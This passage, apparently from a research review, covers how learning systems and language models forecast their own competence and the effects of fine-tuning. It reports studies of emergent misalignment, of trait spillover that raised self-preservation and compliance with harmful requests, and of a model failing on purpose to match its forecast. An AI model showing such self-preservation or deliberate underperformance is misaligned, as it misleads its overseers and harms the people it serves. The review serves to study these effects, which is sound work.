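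| Goal | Past estimate | Present estimate | Absolute progress | Practice by progress | Practice by failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the rabbit (mastered) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 5% | 1% |
| Grow a tomato (improving) | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 87.5% | 28% |
| Grow a lion without water (impossible) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 7.5% | 70% |

When a fifth of the choices are random, the improving goal gets about 77% of the practice and the impossible one about 13%. Because the score uses the absolute difference, a goal also gets more practice when the system starts to forget it. If the estimate for grasping the rabbit later fell from 0.98 to 0.70, that goal's score would rise from 0.02 to 0.28.

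### The Little-Zoo experiments

Gaven and colleagues built the game, Little-Zoo, to test this. The agent can grasp objects, grow a plant by bringing water to a seed, feed the plant to a young herbivore to make it grow, and feed the grown herbivore to a young carnivore. Growing a carnivore takes at least ten actions. Of the goals in the experiments, 80% are impossible, either because a needed object is missing or because they involve growing furniture. Only about one in a thousand involves growing a carnivore.

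The four baselines also choose goals by absolute learning progress, but estimate competence differently. Two regularly stop training to test the agent, one on every goal and the other on samples from groups of goals. The other two use the results of practice, one keeping a separate record for each goal and the other a shared record for each group. The groups were the game's actual categories, with all the impossible goals in their own group, so the grouped methods started with information that MAGELLAN had to learn.

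With 25,000 to 100,000 goals, MAGELLAN's estimates of competence were about as accurate as estimates based on records for groups of goals, and it needed no test episodes. Testing every goal would have taken too many episodes even with the smallest set, so Gaven and colleagues assumed that this baseline would make no errors and calculated only how many episodes it would need. They measured accuracy against test results for groups of goals, so they averaged MAGELLAN's estimates over each group before comparing them. Errors on individual goals could therefore cancel out.

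Next, they trained agents for 500,000 episodes on 25,000 goals, leaving out both testing baselines because they needed too many resources and adding one that picked goals at random. Among the methods that didn't use expert groups, only MAGELLAN reached a 90% success rate in every category. The method that kept records for each expert group learned faster. When it explores, it picks one of five groups at random, and only one group consists of impossible goals. MAGELLAN picks among individual goals, so 80% of its random choices are impossible goals.

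The estimators also covered goals outside the training set. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and observed success rates during training. Each method's estimates are for the agent trained with that method.

| Unseen goals | MAGELLAN | Separate records | Group records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
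| Grow carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

Keeping a separate record for each goal gives any new goal a competence estimate of zero. That estimate was accurate for carnivores only because the agent trained this way never learned to grow them. MAGELLAN predicted well on the three easier types of goal, but it overestimated how well the agent's skill with carnivores would carry over to new scenes. Its estimates were worst on the hardest goals, where the agent is likely to fail and an error model is most useful.

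To test adaptation, Gaven and colleagues took one MAGELLAN-trained agent at ten points in its training, replaced all its goals with unseen ones, and continued training for 50,000 episodes with each method of choosing goals. When the agent was partway through learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN kept giving it carnivore goals and did about as well as group records, and better than separate records or random choice. When the agent was making no progress on anything, MAGELLAN had no learning progress to guide its choices, and group records found new learnable goals sooner. The new goals always came from the old categories, so the test doesn't show how MAGELLAN would handle a new kind of task.

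MAGELLAN also depends on adapting the language model inside the estimator. In one ablation, the estimator kept the original model's representations, and only the small network on top could learn. The agent trained with this version got no further than growing plants. Before training, the goals formed no visible groups on a map of the representations. After full training, similar goals lay close together, and many impossible goals were grouped by the missing object, such as water. People can understand a missing object as a reason for failure, but the researchers had to colour the map by missing object to see this grouping.

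### When past progress misleads

Choosing practice this way assumes that past progress indicates future progress. The simplest example of this assumption failing is at the end of learning. If competence on a goal has just risen from 0.60 to 0.98, its absolute progress is 0.38, but competence can rise by only another 0.02. MAGELLAN will keep choosing the goal until it no longer stores the old estimate.

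Early in learning, an agent may have failed every attempt at both a goal it could soon master and a goal it can never reach. Its past progress is zero on both, so past progress can't distinguish them. MAGELLAN's estimator can help if the learnable goal resembles one the agent is already getting better at. Otherwise the agent has to find the learnable goal by random exploration.

Noise can also look like progress. Suppose a system compares its success rate over the last 50 attempts at a goal with its rate over the previous 50, and each attempt has a 50% chance of success. The two rates will typically differ by about 0.08, even though the system has learned nothing. Taking the absolute value of the difference makes this worse, because chance rises and falls both count as progress. A shared estimator can reduce the problem by pooling results from similar goals.

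Even accurate forecasts of progress on each task may not identify the best one to practise. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) shows that practising the task with the largest expected progress is the best choice if all tasks matter equally, practice on one has no immediate effect on the others, and it doesn't change how much the learner can gain from later training. Learning to use a tool, for example, breaks the last condition if other tasks need that tool.

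Pappalardo and colleagues added a language model's knowledge of how tasks are related. Before training, it read descriptions of 256 goals in Craftax, a survival and crafting game, and of the agent that would learn them. The agent itself was a separate neural network. The language model judged which goals would help with which others, so that progress on a useful prerequisite could count for more. It also listed the skills that would suggest the agent was ready for a goal:

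readiness = sum of (evidence weight × current competence)

If the evidence for "collect 64 wood" came 70% from "collect 32 wood" and 30% from "make an axe", and the agent succeeded at these 60% and 90% of the time, its readiness for "collect 64 wood" would be 0.42 + 0.27 = 0.69. The agent would then practice that goal some of the time, even though it had never reached it.

When only one target goal mattered, the full method reached average success rates of 44% at entering the dungeon, 17% at collecting 64 wood and 79% at placing a furnace. Choosing by absolute learning progress alone reached 2%, 0% and 0% on the same goals. That baseline did not count progress on other goals, so it chose what to practise almost at random until performance on the target improved. On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods finished at about the same level, but the full method learned faster. Training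 only on the target failed on all four targets.

The value placed on prerequisites mattered more than the readiness score. Without that value, no agent succeeded at the wood or furnace goals. The full method's advantage over learning progress alone was much smaller when all 256 goals counted equally. An agent limited to basic actions finished at about the same level with either method, while one that could use skills it had already learned reached 31.3% with the full method and 25.5% with learning progress alone.

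### Choosing training tasks for language models

Several methods from 2026 choose which tasks a language model trains on during reinforcement learning. Some learn to predict the model's competence, while others only measure its recent results.

Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC*, measure progress directly. The language model writes several answers to each question, and each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate of *p*, the average size of the advantage is about 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)). This is largest when half of the answers are right, so a task that depends on luck could keep the highest possible score forever. PAC therefore multiplies the average size by

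1 + (task's recent reward slope / sum of the absolute slopes of all tasks)

Suppose two tasks both have a 50% success rate, but only one is improving. The correction favours real progress, so the improving task scores 2, while the other keeps its base score of 1.

On a mixture of mathematics, programming and logic, PAC raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B to 0.517, compared with 0.487 for the best rival method of choosing tasks and 0.435 for choosing them at random. For the 32-billion-parameter version, its lead over the best rival was only 0.011, about the size of the variation between runs. Removing the progress term hurt performance more than removing the advantage term. PAC keeps statistics for at most nine broad tasks and has no competence model, so it can't estimate success on a particular new question.

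Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models*, predict how a model will do on individual questions. They sort each question's results into three states: all answers wrong, some right, or all right. A hidden Markov model, which estimates how likely a question is to move from one state to another, predicts the question's state at the next training step. The reasoning model then trains on the questions most likely to be in the "some right" state. Each question has its own small competence model, which uses no results from other questions, so an untried question starts with equal chances for all three states.

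*Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest match to MAGELLAN's estimator. A small network learns from the results on all questions and predicts the language model's current success rate on any question, including one the model has never attempted. Qu and colleagues prove that the best possible predictor using results from all questions is at least as accurate as the best one using results from a single question, though a trained network may fall short of this optimum. They report training up to twice as fast as with randomly selected questions.

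Their method uses the predictions to select varied questions of medium difficulty. It doesn't compare the model's current competence with its past competence, so a yes-or-no question that the model can only guess at would look ideal. Qu and colleagues use a shared competence model but don't select questions by progress. Yu and colleagues select partly by progress, without a shared competence model.

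*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also uses a learned predictor, based on Gaussian process regression, which estimates a value for one input from the values at similar inputs. The predictor had lower error than a moving average of recent results for language models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. This supports using a learned predictor, but lower prediction error doesn't by itself show that the language model learns more.

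### When the feedback is wrong

All of these methods treat the recorded outcomes as correct. If a faulty checker accepts wrong answers, measured progress can be highest on the tasks where the system is learning fastest to give those wrong answers.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, show how a network can become confident while learning from false labels, without any sign of trouble in training. They trained a small network to sort images into ten classes, and for the first 6,000 of 20,000 steps they relabelled every 3 as an 8 and every 5 as a 6. The network's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its output probabilities, fell quickly during this period.

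Zhang and colleagues propose a second control loop, Monitor-Trust-Regulator, for learners that can't check their feedback. The monitor tracks how learning is going, the trust estimator uses this to give each experience a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and the regulator multiplies the resulting update by *w*.

They tested the full loop on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The monitor measured how much the robot's policy (its rule for choosing actions) was changing, how consistent its preferred actions were, and how much its uncertainty varied. Every 1,000 steps, the program sorted experiences into two clusters by these measurements and set *w* to the probability that an experience belonged to the more stable one. When random values replaced some of the rewards, average trust fell, then recovered after the true rewards returned. Under noise that left the rewards correct on average, trust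 settled at a moderate level.

With 30% of the rewards replaced at random, the loop raised the average score from 805 to 854, a small gain relative to the standard deviations of 137 and 103 across five runs. The worst score rose from 383 to 634. In a harder test, where false rewards appeared only in certain states, the average rose from 1,054 to 1,914.

These results support using instability as a warning sign, but consistently false feedback can produce stable learning. In the image experiment, the network's confidence rose under the false labels, so a monitor that equated stability with reliability could have rated those labels reliable. Zhang and colleagues used only the monitor and trust estimator in that experiment, and did not test whether a regulator would have limited the damage.

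After the correct labels returned in the same experiment, the network reached about 98% accuracy, but its entropy stayed low. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as "epistemic lock-in", a lasting distortion that accuracy doesn't reveal. However, a network that is right 98% of the time should usually be confident, and so have low entropy. Entropy did distinguish the mislabelled period from the later one with an AUC of 0.81. But entropy normally falls during training, so it could separate early steps from late ones even if every label were correct. Training an identical network on correct labels throughout would show how much of the pattern comes from the false labels.

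## Predicting what training will change and what it will fail to teach

MAGELLAN revises its competence estimates throughout training, but a learning forecast must be made before training starts. The forecaster takes a model, a training set and a test condition, and predicts how the model will behave under that condition after training on that set. For the addition model, the training set might be a million random sums and the test condition might be sums with a five-column cascade.

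The forecast also has to assume a training procedure, because the same examples can have different effects at another learning rate or with more passes through the data. Even with identical settings, two runs can produce different models because the program shuffles the examples at random.

Training can change the behaviour shown in the examples, change behaviour that doesn't appear in them, or weaken an existing ability. It can also fail to teach the skill that the trainers wanted. Most experiments on predicting the effects of training focus on the changes rather than on failures to learn.

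### Why examples in a prompt are a poor substitute

The least compute-intensive way to forecast the effects of training would be to put some of the training examples in a prompt, add a test question and read the model's answer. Language models learn from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, and within the domain of the examples this in-context learning often has much the same effect as fine-tuning.

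Fine-tuning a model on examples and putting examples in its prompt can have very different effects outside the examples' domain. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on bad conduct in one narrow domain leads to bad conduct in others. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security vulnerabilities, and the models then behaved badly on a broad range of subjects unrelated to code. Examples of vulnerable code in a prompt did not have this effect, so a forecaster who relied on prompting would have concluded that the training set was harmless outside programming.

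### Training a model on the results of fine-tuning

Researchers have tried to close this gap by training a model to answer as if it had been through the fine-tuning. Their method, a form of meta-training, takes its labels from models that they actually fine-tuned:

1. They pick two domains, such as career advice for training and financial advice for testing.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the model on bad career advice and ask it a financial question, such as how much to invest. The copy might recommend putting everything into the stock market. That answer is the label.
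3. They show the original model a few of the career examples in a prompt, followed by the same financial question. At first it might refuse to give unethical advice.
4. They adjust the original model's weights to make the copy's answer more likely.

The first experiment divided 100 domains of advice into two sets of 50, one of them for practice. Pairing each practice domain with all 50, including itself, gave 2,500 pairs of training and test domains for meta-training. This required only 50 fine-tuned copies of the model, since each copy could answer questions from all 50 domains. The researchers tested the method on pairs in which the training domain, the test domain or both were new. The new domains were also areas of advice, so they resembled the practice material.

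A judge model rated how evil the predicted answers and the fine-tuned copies' answers were, from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured the typical gap between the two ratings. One baseline was the original model with examples in its prompt and no meta-training. Another shuffled real fine-tuning results among pairs with the same test domain, which removed any information about the training domain. A third shuffled them among pairs with the same training domain.

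The result was negative for a model with 0.5 billion weights. Both shuffled baselines had smaller errors, largely because the meta-trained model got the overall level of misconduct wrong. It also had a lower correlation than the baseline given only the test domain, even though correlation ignores the overall level. That baseline's correlation was nearly perfect for this model, which means that it hardly mattered which bad advice a copy had trained on, so there was little for a forecaster to predict.

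At 4 billion weights, the meta-trained model beat all the baselines on every kind of new pair. Only the real fine-tuning results, which set the noise ceiling, scored better.

But bad advice is an easy case, because anyone who has seen it spread between domains a few times can guess that it will spread to another. It isn't clear that the method would predict this better than a person. The researchers therefore tried personal preferences and trivia, where the links are less obvious. Meta-training worked well there too, with a 14-billion-weight model, though many of the links were still guessable. For example, a model trained to say that its dream job is to be an artist tends to say that it handles stress with creative activities.

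The method failed in one example. A model fine-tuned to use the former German names of cities that are now Polish, such as Danzig, named Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and Germany as the one that is too aggressive. With the examples only in its prompt, the untrained model named Ukraine and Russia. A model with meta-training on unrelated domains named Belgium and Montenegro, so meta-training changed the usual answers but did not move them towards the right ones.

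The researchers also looked for cases that would surprise people, including some from published work, but could not reproduce any surprising generalization in models with up to 14 billion weights. The method's ability to predict surprises is therefore untested.

Meta-training can also change what the model is learning to predict, as self-prediction training did in Blandfort and Pawar. The labels describe the original model, so testing whether the meta-trained model can predict the results of its own fine-tuning would require fine-tuning it too.

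### How training on one trait affects others

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts over a much wider range of behaviour. They took 24 traits, including cooperation, power-seeking and sycophancy, and tried to strengthen each one separately in three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version from before chat training, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. For each trait, they fine-tuned a model on 50 responses that displayed it, then measured all 24 traits again. They repeated this with reinforcement learning, with instructions in a system prompt, and with eight examples in the prompt, though they did not use every method on every model.

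The change in one behaviour caused by training that targeted another is called spillover. To measure it, Hunter and colleagues had a judge model give each response a rating *s* from 0 to 100 for the trait in question. They converted the ratings into a score:

score = average of log[(*s* + 0.5) / (100.5 − *s*)] / σ

spillover from A to B = score on B after training on A − score on B before

Here σ is the typical spread of the converted ratings for that trait. The logarithm stretches the two ends of the scale, where ratings have little room to change. Before the division by σ, a rise from 95 to 99 adds 1.34 to the score, while a rise from 50 to 75 adds 1.09.

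Hunter and colleagues then asked each model whether fine-tuning it on one trait would raise, lower or not change another. The models could reason before answering, and each forecast averaged several answers. They predicted the direction of this spillover in themselves with 60% accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5, forecasting as an outsider, reached 64%. It could read the test definitions but not the results, and it made one set of forecasts for all three models.

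The comparison provides no evidence of privileged access, but a one-way test against a far more capable model can't rule it out. The percentages also don't show how much either forecaster understood about a particular training set, since a forecaster could score well by always predicting a trait's usual direction.

A separate measure, rank correlation, compares forecasts with the measured spillover in both size and direction. A forecaster scores well by ranking the largest increases at one end and the largest decreases at the other.

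| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with fine-tuning spillover |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B's forecast for itself | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |

The other two models' forecasts for themselves scored 0.24 and 0.25. The rows don't all cover the same models and runs, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between the top two rows and the rest is large. The better forecasts all come from running an experiment. Writing a system prompt and measuring the traits takes little compute because it involves no training, but the best forecast requires having already trained other models on the same data.

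The effects of examples in the prompt predicted those of fine-tuning poorly in Qwen3.5-9B (a correlation of 0.16) but well in its base version (0.67). Chat training may therefore be part of the reason that prompts and fine-tuning have different effects, although this comparison covers only two models.

### Changes that don't depend on the training target

The fourth row of the table is the most awkward result for anyone trying to forecast the effects of a particular training set. This method predicts how training on cooperation affects sycophancy by taking the average change in sycophancy after training on all the other traits, without using the fact that the target is cooperation.

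Hunter and colleagues call this general change "drift". After fine-tuning on a wide range of traits, Qwen3.5-9B became more likely to claim that it is sentient, refused fewer harmful requests and showed less care for the user. The pattern closely matched the difference between Qwen3.5-9B and its base version, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 24 traits. One interpretation is that fine-tuning on almost anything undoes part of the chat training.

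So predicting that this model will become more like its base version works well, and it requires no knowledge of the training data. Claude's forecasts were worse, even though they used the target trait. The comparison isn't quite fair, because measuring drift requires the results of many earlier training runs, which Claude didn't have. But just three training runs on neutral data, designed to bring out no particular trait, gave forecasts with a correlation of 0.34, about as good as Claude's best.

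Some effects are specific to the trait, so drift can't explain everything. Training on claims of sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10 on the spillover scale. Training on cooperation lowered agreeableness and care for the user, and made the models more willing to carry out harmful requests (+0.84). Hunter and colleagues had also made forecasts based on correlations between traits in people. These forecasts predicted the opposite effects for cooperation and reached a correlation of 0.32 overall. Each combination of trait, method and model had only one training run, so individual effects are less certain than the overall pattern.

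### A line shared by different models

Other models were also a good guide in a study of emergent misalignment. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often they then gave unsafe advice in others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings. For each pair of domains, the results fell close to a straight line after a transformation:

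Φ⁻¹(rate in the other domain) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, the line predicts a rate of 31% for repairs when half of a model's medical answers are unsafe, and 54% when 84% are unsafe.

Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to all the models but one and used it to predict the results of the one left out. The predictions accounted for a median of 67% of the variation in unsafe advice and 94% in sycophancy, which they studied in the same way. One exception was OLMo-3-7B. After training on unsafe sports advice, its slope for medical advice was 0.16, compared with between 0.39 and 0.66 in the other models.

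The line can't forecast learning by itself, because its input is the rate of unsafe answers in the training domain after training. A forecaster would first have to predict that rate, and could then use the line to predict how far the unsafe behaviour spreads beyond that domain.

Ordinary settings such as learning rate and weight decay mostly moved models along the line. They reduced the spread of bad behaviour mainly by making the model learn less of it. Changing which layers could learn changed the slope. For medical training and repair questions, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. A forecast based on training one set of layers may therefore be wrong for the other, even with the same model and examples.

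### Predicting transfer from features

A forecaster with access to a network's activations can look for the parts that training is likely to change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, used sparse autoencoders to predict which school and university subjects would be most affected by training on mathematics. Their method has two steps, neither of which involves fine-tuning:

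1. Run the model on the training questions, with and without worked solutions from the training set in the prompt. Record the 100 features that change most.
2. Run it on questions from another subject, with and without worked solutions from that subject. The more those 100 features change, the higher the subject's transfer score.

The first step relies on examples in a prompt, which are a poor guide to how a fine-tuned model will answer. They were a better guide to where fine-tuning would act inside the network. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57 of the 100 features that the prompt changed most were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. The overlap was much lower for raw activations, where the effects of fine-tuning were more evenly spread.

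Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 817 mathematical problems and tested them on other subjects. For all three models, the transfer scores correlated above 0.75 with the actual changes in accuracy. A model's activations without the first step showed no meaningful correlation.

The scores predict the size of a change but not its direction. This mattered less in this experiment because the training lowered accuracy in nearly every subject, but in one model accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points in biology and fell by 9.8 in engineering. The correlations are also probably too high, because Zhang and colleagues calculated them only for the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, and leaving out the middle of a range usually strengthens a correlation.

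The method did poorly on reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts and there are no supervised solutions to put in the prompt. The correlation became much stronger when the researchers replaced the predicted features with those that had actually changed, so the difficulty lies mainly in predicting which features will change. For fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues added 220 examples from engineering and law to the mathematical data, divided in proportion to the two scores. The resulting model performed more evenly across the two subjects.

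*From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes another method of predicting, without asking the model for a forecast, what unintended behaviour a training set would produce. On one task with Qwen2.5-32B, it predicted that the behaviour would appear in 23.2% of cases, but the rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%. Methods based on keywords and on meaning had predicted 0%. The forecast would have been a useful warning, but it was far too low as an estimate. In four timed comparisons with other models, prediction took 10% to 27% as much computing time as fine-tuning.

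### How much of the outcome anyone could predict

Some of the error in a forecast comes from the forecaster and some from training itself. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, separate what more information could remove from what it could not. They imagine an ideal forecaster who watches the first *c* steps of a training run and then predicts the final score:

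expected squared error = irreducible part + reducible part

The irreducible part is the uncertainty that would remain even after watching the whole run. The reducible part comes from having seen only the beginning, and it shrinks as *c* grows. Luo and colleagues model it as *K*/*c*^α, where *K* sets its size and α sets how quickly it falls.

Suppose the irreducible part is 1 and *K* is 16. If α is 1, the expected error falls to 2 after 16 steps. If α is 0.5, it takes 256 steps to fall that far. The expected error can't go below 1 in either case, however good the forecaster is. A learning forecast in the strict sense is made before the first step, when the reducible part is largest.

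Luo and colleagues did 1,500 fine-tuning runs with different random seeds for each task and each trial length. On sentiment classification, the uncertainty fell almost immediately, so facts about the model and data were nearly enough to predict the result. On school maths problems (GSM8K), it fell slowly because training often went long periods without visible progress. On tasks with noisy or ambiguous labels, much of the uncertainty never went away.

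Luo and colleagues use the spread between runs as a stand-in for forecasting error. They did not measure how accurate an actual forecaster was. Their results do give a reason to expect early forecasts to be weakest for skills like multi-step arithmetic, where the outcome may remain undecided long after training has begun.

### Which old abilities will disappear

Fine-tuning on a new task often damages old abilities, a problem known as forgetting. *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024) turned this into a forecasting task. The researchers took an example that a model got wrong, fine-tuned the model on it for a few steps, and checked questions that the model had answered correctly before. The forecaster has to predict which of those answers will become wrong.

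*Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) predicts which old examples a model will get worse at when it learns a new task. It uses a table with a row for each new task, a column for each old example, and entries for how much the task worsens the model's performance on the example. A few underlying patterns account for much of the table, so a program can measure some entries in a new row and estimate the rest. This method, called matrix completion, is also used to recommend films.

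A simpler baseline adds two numbers, one for how much forgetting the new task generally causes and one for how easily the old example is generally forgotten. The second number resembles drift, because it predicts that the same examples will be forgotten whatever the model is learning. Matrix completion can also represent a task that makes the model forget one group of examples but not another.

The program fills in a new row from a few measured entries, which normally come from the model after it has trained on the new task. The forecast then avoids the need to test every old example, but it comes too late to prevent the training. Another version takes the measurements from a model that has trained for only a few steps.

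*TuneAhead* (2026) similarly uses a short trial run. It measures accuracy on an unrelated task before and after the trial and treats a drop as an early sign of forgetting. For example, a fall from 80% to 77% after a few steps would be a warning that full training may do much more damage. Because the drop is a single number for the whole task, it doesn't identify which examples are at risk.

A forecaster also has to specify what counts as forgotten. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained small networks to produce sequences from an artificial grammar, then deleted some of the grammar's rules and fine-tuned the networks on sequences that followed only the remaining ones. The networks quickly stopped using the deleted rules in what they wrote. But when given a sequence that used those rules, they could still interpret them and predict what came next, and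 they lost this ability only after much longer training. A forecast that a model will forget a rule could therefore be correct about what the model writes even though the model can still interpret the rule.

### Skills that training will fail to teach

Predicting which skills a model will still lack after training is a different problem from predicting how training will change it. Suppose the addition model is about to practise on a new set of sums. A forecaster might predict that it will become worse at spelling or start writing shorter answers, but neither prediction shows whether it will learn to handle cascades. To predict a failure to learn, the forecaster has to identify something the training is meant to teach and predict that the model will still get it wrong after this amount of practice on these examples.

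Forecasters also cannot assume that a model learns everything its data imply. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn that B is A. A model might learn who a composer's mother was but be unable to name the composer when given the mother's name. The meta-training project tried to use this weakness, with 50 relations and their inverses, but this was one of the cases where it could not reproduce surprising behaviour in small models.

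The closest evidence concerns whole training runs. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the settings, code and first 20% of the results for 682 real runs and asked them to predict the rest. The best language models predicted smooth loss curves about as accurately as the best curve-fitting method, or slightly more so. They were clearly better than curve fitting at predicting the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, but still far from accurate.

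In one experiment, language models correctly predicted the effect of a change to a training run before it took effect. Zhao and colleagues trained small models with and without a code change that froze one set of weights partway through training. The forecasting models saw only the part of the run before the freeze, so they knew about the change only from a description. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly picked the run that would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the measured rise was 0.116.

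Predicting which runs would fail was much harder. Zhao and colleagues compared 100 runs that failed with 200 similar runs that did not. When the failure was 2% of the training budget away, the best language models told the two groups apart with an AUC of 0.73. When it was 10% away, the AUC was between 0.61 and 0.67. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, the best general method caught 41% of the failures.

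Even an accurate warning of this kind wouldn't identify a skill the model will fail to learn. A run can finish normally with a low loss even though the model hasn't learned a particular skill. For example, five-column cascades are so rare among random sums that a model could fail on all of them with almost no effect on its loss curve.

None of these studies directly tests whether a system can predict, before training, which skills it will still lack afterwards. But Hunter and colleagues recorded failures that a system could have been asked to predict. In 24 of their 240 attempts to strengthen a trait, the trait barely moved or went the wrong way. Ten of these were fine-tuning runs. Training on neuroticism failed in all three models, while training on agreeableness, care for the user and care for animals failed in both chat models but succeeded in the base version. The chat models may already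 have been so agreeable and caring that they had little room to improve. Traits are not skills, but in these runs training failed to produce the intended change. Because the study was about spillover, Hunter and colleagues excluded the 24 attempts from the analysis, and no forecaster had to predict which would fail.

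## How to test whether a system predicts its own failures

A record of failures, like the 24 failed attempts that Hunter and colleagues set aside, can test self-prediction only if somebody collects the forecasts before the results exist. For the addition model's present failures, such a test has five steps:

1. Fix the conditions. The testers list the kinds of sum, define a failure, and settle anything else that affects the result, such as whether the model can use a calculator. If they group the sums after seeing the results, they can pick a grouping that makes the forecasts look good.
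2. Hold out whole conditions. The testers use some conditions to choose the wording of their questions and to fit any predictors, and they keep the rest for the final test.
3. Freeze the forecasts. The testers record the forecasts and the scoring rules before running the test. They ask for the forecasts in a separate conversation, so that the model can't fail on purpose to match its own prediction.
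4. Measure the failure rates. The model attempts many sums of each kind, with the same settings as in normal use.
5. Score the forecasts against the measured rates, and compare the scores with those of simpler predictors.

In one evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar kept every cybersecurity task for the final test, so no method could adjust to that domain. They also calculated how much it matters to fix the question settings before seeing the results. Choosing the best settings for each model and evaluation afterward would have raised the average correlation of direct self-reports by 0.07, when the correlation in their main result was only 0.04.

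The fourth step needs repetition because one attempt gives only a 0 or a 1. When Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its program would use certain functions, Zeng and colleagues checked five programs, and one used them. Five attempts are enough to rule out 92% but not 50%, since a 50% chance would produce one such program or none about 19% of the time. To measure the failure rate for a whole condition, the attempts also have to cover many different sums, because a hundred attempts at 555 + 446 measure the failure rate only for that sum.

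A biased grader can distort results more than a small sample. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) measured how well four language models' token probabilities indicate whether their trivia answers are right. Earlier versions of the paper reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. But the automatic grader had rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, and some models write longer sentences than others. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. With a better grader, Mistral-7B's measured accuracy rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, and its confidence went from the most informative of the four to the third most informative. The relationship between accuracy and how informative a model's confidence was weakened on one dataset and disappeared on the other.

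### Two forecasts with the same correlation

The invented results below show why one score is not enough. The last column is the average failure rate of other models under the same conditions.

| Condition | Measured failure rate | Self-forecast | Other models' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

Here are the scores for the two predictors, a constant forecast of 0.35 (the overall failure rate), and a perfect forecast of all four rates.

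| Score | Self-forecast | Other models' average | Constant 0.35 | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.98 | 0.98 | undefined | 1 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.225 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Signed bias | −0.225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.256 | 0.178 | 0.228 | 0.175 |
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Correlation measures how closely the forecasts and the measured rates follow a straight line. It does not depend on their level or scale, so the self-forecast gets 0.98 even though the forecast failure rate under condition D is 20% and the measured rate is 70%. Correlation is undefined for a forecast that never varies.

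The self-forecast has a higher mean absolute error (the average size of the gap between forecast and measurement) than the constant. But this measure doesn't show whether a predictor can tell the conditions apart, and a constant can score well whenever the true rates are close together.

Signed bias is the average of forecast minus measurement. By this measure, the model underestimates its failures by 22.5 points. Signed bias can hide errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The other models' average is off by 0.05 under all four conditions, but its bias is zero because it is too high in two and too low in two.

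The Brier score works on single attempts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of failure and the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If the true rate is *y* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is

*y*(1 − *y*) + (*f* − *y*)²

The first term is noise, which averages 0.175 in this example, so even the perfect forecast doesn't reach zero. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination, so a bad score doesn't show which is the cause.

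AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate failures from successes, with a tie between a failure and a success counting half. Like correlation, it ignores whether the forecasts are too high or too low overall. A forecast for a whole condition gives every sum in that condition the same number and can't separate failures from successes within it, so no such forecast can score above 0.77 here.

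Multiplying the self-forecast by 4 and subtracting 0.15 gives 0.05, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.65. Each of these is off by 0.05, exactly as good as the other models' average. So the model's ordering of the conditions is useful, and the trouble lies in its scale. To correct the scale, though, somebody has to measure the model's failures under other conditions. (Fitting the formula to these same four rates, as here, is cheating.)

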